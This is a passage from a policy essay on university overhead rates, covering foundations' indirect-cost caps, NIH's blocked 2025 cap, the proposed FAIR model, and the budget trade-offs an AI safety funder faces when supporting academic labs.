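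The professor can answer that they submitted no proposal and that BERI applied for its own grant to do its own charitable work. BERI has supported Berkeley groups since 2017, which suggests the campus tolerates the practice. That history doesn't prove the practice complies with the policy, and other campuses may read the policy differently.

An exception probably won't solve this problem at UCLA, because help for a lab is meant to overlap with the lab's research. A better remedy is to describe the arrangement to the contracts and grants office before the funder pays and ask for a written answer. If the office objects to the engineer, the nonprofit can pass that part of the grant to the university and keep the money for travel and events.

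The clearest warning sign is the professor's name in the charity's proposal. UC San Diego's *Exceptions to Conduct Research Outside the University FAQs* treat a person as conducting research if a proposal, application or award includes them, unless they are listed only as a member of an outside company and have no role in the project. Leaving out the professor's name wouldn't help if the professor runs the work. The campus doesn't review exceptions retroactively, so a professor who discovers the rule halfway through should stop and ask before committing more money.

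Other funders may also notice a hidden grant. Harvard Medical School requires its faculty to list any outside grant in the "other support" statements they give research sponsors. Federal agencies want to know about all resources for a researcher's work, wherever the work happens. A professor who hides an outside grant from the dean may also mislead a federal agency.

A professor who holds a formal role at the charity faces more restrictions. At Stanford University, even an unpaid position can make an outside organisation a "related entity". The professor then can't bring its staff into Stanford research, choose it as a vendor or use Stanford's facilities for its purposes, and current students can't take part in its activities. A full-time Stanford professor also can't be the charity's executive director. A professor who wants help from a support nonprofit is therefore better off not joining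 its board or staff.

### Does outside routing evade the university's costs?

Universities have a reasonable complaint about labs that buy help from outside the university. The engineer may use the university's office space, network and administrative staff while the university collects no overhead. At a 60 percent rate, the engineer's $40,000 in the $500,000 lab would have brought the university $24,000. Harvard University gives overhead as one reason for running projects through its own accounts.

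Defenders of outside routing reply that remote engineers, flights and cloud computing use very few campus resources. BERI finds the contractor and handles the pay, so if the university charged full overhead, the funder would be paying for work the university didn't do.

Off-campus rates at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford partly support the defenders' case. These rates are about half the on-campus rates, and they still cover payroll and grants offices, which a BERI contractor mostly doesn't need. For someone who works from home, the university's unpaid costs are probably well below Carnegie Mellon's 26 percent, or $10,400 for this engineer. The unpaid costs are much higher for someone who uses a desk in the lab every day.

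Outside routing can also raise the rate for everyone else. The hypothetical university with $400 million of eligible research costs had a facilities rate of 32 percent. If its labs moved $20 million of those costs outside and its buildings cost the same to run, the rate would rise to about 33.7 percent. Critics can fairly say that the remaining sponsors would pay more for the same buildings, though defenders can reply that the purchases moved outside had been subsidising research that needs more space.

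If a contractor recruits volunteers to test whether a model deceives them, somebody still has to review the risks to those volunteers. The professor should take such a study to the university's ethics board, regardless of who pays the contractor or how much the arrangement saves on overhead.

A lab can answer much of the complaint by using outside money for work done outside the university. If the engineer needs a desk on campus, the nonprofit can offer to pay for the space, or the funder can include the job in the university's award. If the university has accepted a 10 percent cap on overhead, it would receive only $4,000 on the engineer's $40,000, so it loses little if that engineer works from home on a nonprofit's payroll.

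## Who pays the overhead that a cap leaves out

Under a 10 percent overhead cap, a foundation pays $50,000 towards the shared costs of the $500,000 lab, while the university's full rate would bring in $228,000. Universities say the missing $178,000 is a real expense they must cover from tuition, endowment income or other funds. Critics reply that universities keep accepting such grants, so supporting research must cost them much less than their negotiated rates suggest. The answer also matters for federal funding, because in 2025 the US government cited foundations' caps as a reason to cut its own overhead payments.

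### How much overhead goes unrecovered

Unrecovered overhead is the part of a project's overhead that its funder doesn't pay. US universities reported $7.07 billion of it in fiscal year 2024, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which runs the federal survey of university research spending. That was 6 percent of the $117.7 billion that universities spent on research, and nearly a quarter of the $30.2 billion that came from their own funds.

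Universities calculate this figure rather than taking it from their accounts. NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire* tells them to apply the relevant overhead rate to externally funded research, preferably project by project, and subtract the overhead the sponsor paid. The $7.07 billion is therefore roughly the extra money universities would have received if every sponsor had paid the applicable rate. If negotiated rates overstate universities' research costs, the total overstates their loss too, so critics of those rates have little reason to accept it as proof.

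Universities think the 2023 total of $6.8 billion is too low. AAU, an association of leading research universities, points out that it left out administrative costs above the federal limit of 26 percent. *Fully Accounting for America's Research Investments*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that universities probably underreport their own research spending overall. The University of Michigan reported that 35 percent of its research spending came from its own funds, while the University of Washington reported 7 percent. Both are large public universities with medical schools and substantial federal research money, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in bookkeeping.

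### What funders actually pay

Comparing a 10 percent cap with a 60 percent negotiated rate exaggerates the gap between foundations and the government, because the government doesn't pay the negotiated rate on every direct cost. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) measures the difference between the negotiated and paid rates for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It matches rate agreements to grant records for 354 institutions, which received about 85 percent of NIH's outside research funding over 20 years.

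Negotiated rates at these institutions averaged 58 percent, but when the economists divided the overhead NIH paid by all direct costs, the average effective rate was only 42 percent. Part of the difference comes from excluded costs, such as equipment, and from lower caps on some grants, such as 8 percent on training grants. The median negotiated rate rose from about 43 to 56 percent over 40 years, while the effective rate at most universities stayed between about 35 and 45 percent. The rise in negotiated rates, which critics often mention, therefore brought universities little extra overhead per dollar of direct costs. All three economists acknowledge that they work at universities that could lose from federal cuts, but they calculated the effective rates from NIH grant records.

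Graddy-Reed and colleagues made a similar calculation for different kinds of funder, using confidential records of 42,007 science and engineering awards active between 2003 and 2012 at four large research universities. Federal funders paid an average of 41.2 percent of direct costs in overhead, companies 34.3 percent, and nonprofits 9.8 percent. After adjusting for the university, the field, and the size and length of the award, the researchers found that nonprofits still paid 28.4 percentage points less than federal funders.

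The typical gap is therefore about 30 points, not 50. It may be smaller still, because foundations often define direct costs more broadly than the government does. Graddy-Reed and colleagues describe nonprofits that pay a usage charge for a professor's office and equipment but won't pay for utilities or the library. The 9.8 percent excludes such charges, and the researchers don't estimate their total.

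Federal grants don't cover all of their overhead either. Azoulay and colleagues cite an analysis in which the University of California, San Francisco recovered 64 percent of the indirect costs of its federal grants in 2014. About two thirds of the shortfall came from caps and exclusions, and the rest from rate negotiations. They also cite an analysis in which US universities recovered around 70 percent on average. A university therefore can't count on a surplus from federal overhead to make up for a foundation's cap.

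By a rough estimate from these rates, foundations and other nonprofits account for between 28 and 42 percent of the $7.07 billion in unrecovered overhead. They funded $6.7 billion of university research in 2024. If they paid 9.8 percent overhead, about $6.1 billion of that was direct costs. Paying NIH's effective rate of 42 percent would have cost them about $2.0 billion more, and paying 58 percent on every direct cost would have cost about $2.9 billion more. The estimate applies an old average from four universities to the whole country, but it suggests that other funders account for more than half of the unrecovered overhead.

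### What accepting a low rate proves

The critics' best evidence is that universities readily accept low rates. NIH (2025) cited an analysis in which 67 of 72 universities were willing to accept research grants that paid no overhead. Harvard required 15 percent and the California Institute of Technology 20 percent. Only MIT, the University of Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham refused to go below their federal rates.

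This evidence doesn't show that the overhead rate a university accepts equals its true cost. If it did, research at those 67 universities would have no shared costs, and even NIH didn't believe that, since it proposed to pay 15 percent. A university that accepts a grant with no overhead has shown only that it prefers the grant to no grant. It may be willing to pay for some of the research itself because the work trains students, keeps a good professor or adds to its reputation.

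Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between marginal and average cost. A project's marginal cost is how much the university's spending rises when it takes the project on. If a theory group hires one more postdoc, the university may already have an empty desk, and the payroll and grants offices can absorb the extra work. A capped grant that pays a few thousand dollars in overhead could easily cover the added cost. A negotiated rate is based on average cost, which includes a share of the cost of buildings and staff that the university would have had anyway.

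The critics' claim that 10 percent covers the next grant is compatible with the universities' claim that it wouldn't cover all of them. If the university took on fifty more labs, it would run out of desks and need another building and more accountants. Somebody would have to pay for these, even though each lab seemed to add no such costs when it arrived.

When a funder with a low cap grows, the overhead it leaves unpaid can become a problem for universities, as happened with NIH. Azoulay and colleagues recount that after the Second World War NIH paid a flat 8 percent for overhead, because it saw its grants as help for scientists' own projects rather than as purchases of research. Its programme then grew much faster than expected. In 1951 an administrator at the University of Minnesota complained that unpaid costs were taking money from teaching and infrastructure, and by 1954 an internal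 NIH memo described the 8 percent limit as a "hindrance" to research. NIH raised its maximum to 15 percent in 1958 and 20 percent in 1963, and Congress removed the limit in 1966.

Universities' complaints don't prove what their costs were. During the war, the government promised its research contractors that they would neither profit nor lose, and it paid universities overhead of 50 percent of salaries. Later audits found that 51 percent of the large contractors, a group that included companies, had received too much. But the officials running NIH came to agree with the universities about the 8 percent limit, even though a higher rate left less money for research projects.

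Foundations are far less important to universities than NIH became. Nonprofits paid for 5.7 percent of university research in 2024, compared with 55 percent for the federal government, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The nonprofit share was down from 6.9 percent in 2018. In computer and information sciences, it was under 3 percent, or $110 million out of nearly $4 billion.

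These national shares make a low cap easier to defend, but they can mislead a funder that concentrates its money. If one foundation's grants pay for a third of the research in a small department, the dean can't treat those grants as a minor supplement. The university may have to rent space or hire a grants administrator because of that foundation alone.

### Who makes up the difference

The federal survey doesn't record which revenue pays for unrecovered overhead, so it can't confirm the claim that students pay through tuition. Graddy-Reed and colleagues list endowment income, gifts and bequests among the sources of universities' own research money. Some universities may also use overhead payments from other grants.

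Federal rules prevent a university from raising its negotiated rate to make up for a foundation's low payments. But once the government has reimbursed overhead, the university can spend the money on any legitimate expense, according to Science's *U.S. academics call for reforms in research overhead payments* (2025). Some legislators call this money a "slush fund". Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser who led the universities' effort to reform overhead, conceded that many institutions use it to balance their budgets instead of reinvesting it in research.

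Federal overhead may help universities accept capped grants, even if it doesn't formally pay for them. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that nonprofits and companies paid lower overhead rates in fields where the federal government provided more of the research money. They suggest that universities are more willing to accept a low rate once federal grants have brought in enough overhead. This is a correlation, and the fields may differ in other ways.

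Some fields probably subsidise others too. In the four universities' records, computer science and mathematics projects paid the highest effective overhead rate, at 46 percent, compared with an average of 35.2 percent for all fields, although they generally need less laboratory space. Their rate is probably high because they spend more on salaries and less on equipment, which is exempt from overhead.

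This weakens the complaint against an alignment theory group with a capped grant. At a 60 percent rate, the university would charge $300,000 on the group's $500,000 budget, but the group probably doesn't add that much to shared costs. Graddy-Reed and colleagues measured what funders paid, not what each field cost, so they can't say how large the subsidy is.

### Whether research needs all of the overhead

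Universities might spend more on overhead than they need to. Azoulay and colleagues describe a concern that reimbursement encourages universities to expand. A 1982 rule change let them recover interest on construction debt, and one historian of the system thinks this may have contributed to a campus building boom. If so, universities do incur these average costs, but partly because the government is willing to pay them.

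Anthony Le of the University of Chicago and his co-authors studied a reform aimed at this kind of problem. In 1996, new cost accounting standards required universities to separate direct from indirect costs and classify them consistently, and limited which expenses the government would reimburse. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further*, the researchers found that after universities adopted the standards, research cost less and universities allocated costs more consistently across projects and over time. They found no observable change in the number of publications or patents.

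Le credits the savings mainly to better screening. With clearer budgets, NIH could turn down applicants more likely to spend the money on things other than research. Closer supervision after the award seems to have mattered less.

The study suggests that universities could produce as many papers and patents for less money, which gives critics some support. But it doesn't support a flat cap, because a cap would cut payments to efficient and wasteful universities alike. Counts of papers and patents can also miss damage that takes years to appear, such as damage from poor building maintenance. The most useful lesson for a foundation is to ask applicants to list shared services in the same way, so that it can compare their budgets.

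### How foundations' caps entered federal policy

On 7 February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay 15 percent overhead on all new grants and on future spending from existing university grants. It justified the rate partly by pointing to what foundations paid. The Gates Foundation paid universities at most 10 percent, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid 12 percent, and the John Templeton Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative paid 15 percent. NIH argued that universities "readily accept grants from these foundations".

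Graddy-Reed and colleagues had warned of this argument four years earlier, writing that universities could make overhead look unnecessary and weaken their own negotiating position by accepting different rates from different funders. NIH's comparison did not account for differences in what foundations count as direct costs, or for the much larger share of research that the government pays for.

A 15 percent overhead rate would have cut most institutions' NIH funding by 15 to 20 percent, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank IFP. Azoulay and colleagues projected that at least a dozen institutions would each lose more than $100 million a year. An AI safety funder could not cause losses that large by keeping its overhead cap.

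The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department announced similar caps, and courts blocked them all. On 5 March 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts barred NIH from applying its cap anywhere in the country, according to *F&A Cost Reimbursement Materials & Resources* from COGR, an association that advises universities on research rules. *US must pay university group's legal fees* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a judge ruled against the Defense Department's cap that December and that the government dropped its appeal. The department had relied on the other agencies' caps as a precedent, although courts had blocked those too. In August 2026 the same judge ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 in legal fees to AAU, which had helped to bring the case.

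Congress also kept negotiated rates in its funding laws for 2026. A separate defence law stops the Defense Department from changing its rates until it has worked with researchers on an alternative and planned a transition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research*.

In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tried a less direct approach. Its proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules would not change how rates are negotiated. But in *Key Issues within OMB Uniform Guidance Revision Proposal* (2026), APLU, an association of public universities, quotes an instruction to prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates, "all else being equal". Zhang reports that political appointees would make those decisions. The proposal would also stop federal grants from paying for journal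 subscriptions and, in most cases, publication fees. In *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026), the university associations COGR, AAU and APLU argue that such restrictions would reduce overhead payments without a formal cap.

The Education Department has proposed going further by favouring applicants who agree to charge less overhead than their negotiated rate, or none. If federal agencies adopt these preferences, universities may start to compete on overhead, and foundations with no cap could then benefit from lower published rates. But universities might be less willing to accept other foundations' caps, because they would have less federal overhead to make up the difference.

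Congress has frozen the rule, and any substantially similar one, until 11 December 2026 unless it extends the freeze, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026). The deadline was still mid-December on 5 November, when Knott (2026) reported in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* that other agencies were copying parts of the proposal into their own policies. OMB must consider at least 164,000 comments before it finalises the rule. The rule will probably face a legal challenge.

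### What the FAIR model would mean for a capped funder

University associations responded to the 2025 caps by designing a replacement for negotiated rates. They published two drafts that June and later proposed the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, which would charge more costs to individual projects.

The first draft set standard rates by type of institution and research. A research university would receive 25 percent, plus 7 percent for laboratory work and up to 10 percent for general research operations. These were percentages of the whole project cost, so they look lower than rates calculated only on the costs other than overhead. An alignment group without a laboratory could receive up to 35 percent of the total, which equals about 54 percent of those other costs.

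The second draft would have changed more for foundations. A university would account for each project's expenses under eight headings and treat them all as direct costs. A ninth heading would cover general operations that the university couldn't divide by project. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill already keeps accounts detailed enough to do this.

Suppose a university adopts this approach and charges the $500,000 lab another $100,000 for office space, data storage and help with research regulations, raising the lab's direct costs to $600,000. A funder that caps only indirect costs, at 10 percent of direct costs, would then pay $660,000 instead of $550,000 under the same policy. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as expenses that a university hasn't allocated to a specific project, so its wording might well allow this.

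A funder could avoid an unexpectedly high bill by listing the shared services it will pay for directly, or by limiting their total. It could also lower its overhead percentage, since the remaining overhead would cover less. In return for the higher bill, the funder would learn what the lab's space and services cost, and could question any item that seemed too expensive.

FAIR is not about to replace the current system. OMB has objected that the model might increase payments to large organisations and leave the system complex and inefficient. But the defence law requires an alternative before the Defense Department can change its rates, so a version of FAIR could return. A foundation writing a new overhead policy would benefit from defining direct costs carefully now.

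### Full costing in Britain

British universities already calculate the full cost of each project, including its share of buildings and administration, and charities usually pay less than that. Suppose a project has £100,000 of direct costs and £60,000 of shared costs. A charity that pays 10 percent overhead provides £110,000, and the project's budget shows a £50,000 shortfall that the university has to cover from other sources. A US professor with a capped grant may never see the equivalent figure. Graddy-Reed and colleagues expect full costing to make research costs clearer but to cause more arguments between researchers and administrators over how to divide them.

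### The choice for a safety funder

An AI safety funder can pay a higher overhead rate, pay for more shared costs directly, or keep its cap. The table compares these choices for a funder with $11 million a year to spend on labs like the $500,000 one.

| Policy | Cost of one lab | Labs funded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% cap | $550,000 | 20.0 |
| 15% cap | $575,000 | 19.1 |
| 10% cap, with $100,000 of shared costs charged directly | $660,000 | 16.7 |
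| Full 60% rate | $728,000 | 15.1 |

Paying more overhead makes most sense when the funder wants a university to build something lasting. A new alignment centre with twenty staff needs administrators and more space than a few spare desks. Azoulay and colleagues point out that overhead lets universities invest in research capacity before they know which projects will use it. A higher rate may also win over a dean who would otherwise discourage professors from applying. Raising the rate from 10 to 15 percent means the same budget supports about one fewer lab in twenty. The main objection is that the university can spend the extra money elsewhere, so the funder might ask for a commitment of space or staff in return.

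A funder that knows which shared services a lab lacks can pay for them directly, for example by funding part of a coordinator's salary. The university gets money for a real cost, and the funder knows what it has bought. This works better for large awards than for small ones, because somebody has to measure the lab's use of each service and make sure the university doesn't also recover the cost through overhead.

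Keeping the cap is easiest to justify for a theory group that uses existing offices, at a university that gets little of its research money from the funder. The extra cost to the university is probably far below its negotiated rate, and the university can refuse the money. A funder that considers alignment research urgent can reasonably prefer to support twenty labs under the cap rather than fifteen at the full negotiated rate. It has little reason to worry that the government will cite its cap as another example, because NIH already had much larger foundations to cite.

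Most safety funders could keep a 10 percent overhead cap as their standard policy and pay directly for project costs that a university can document. They should be more willing to make exceptions when they have become one of a department's main funders, because the department can no longer treat the work they fund as an addition that its existing staff and buildings can support.
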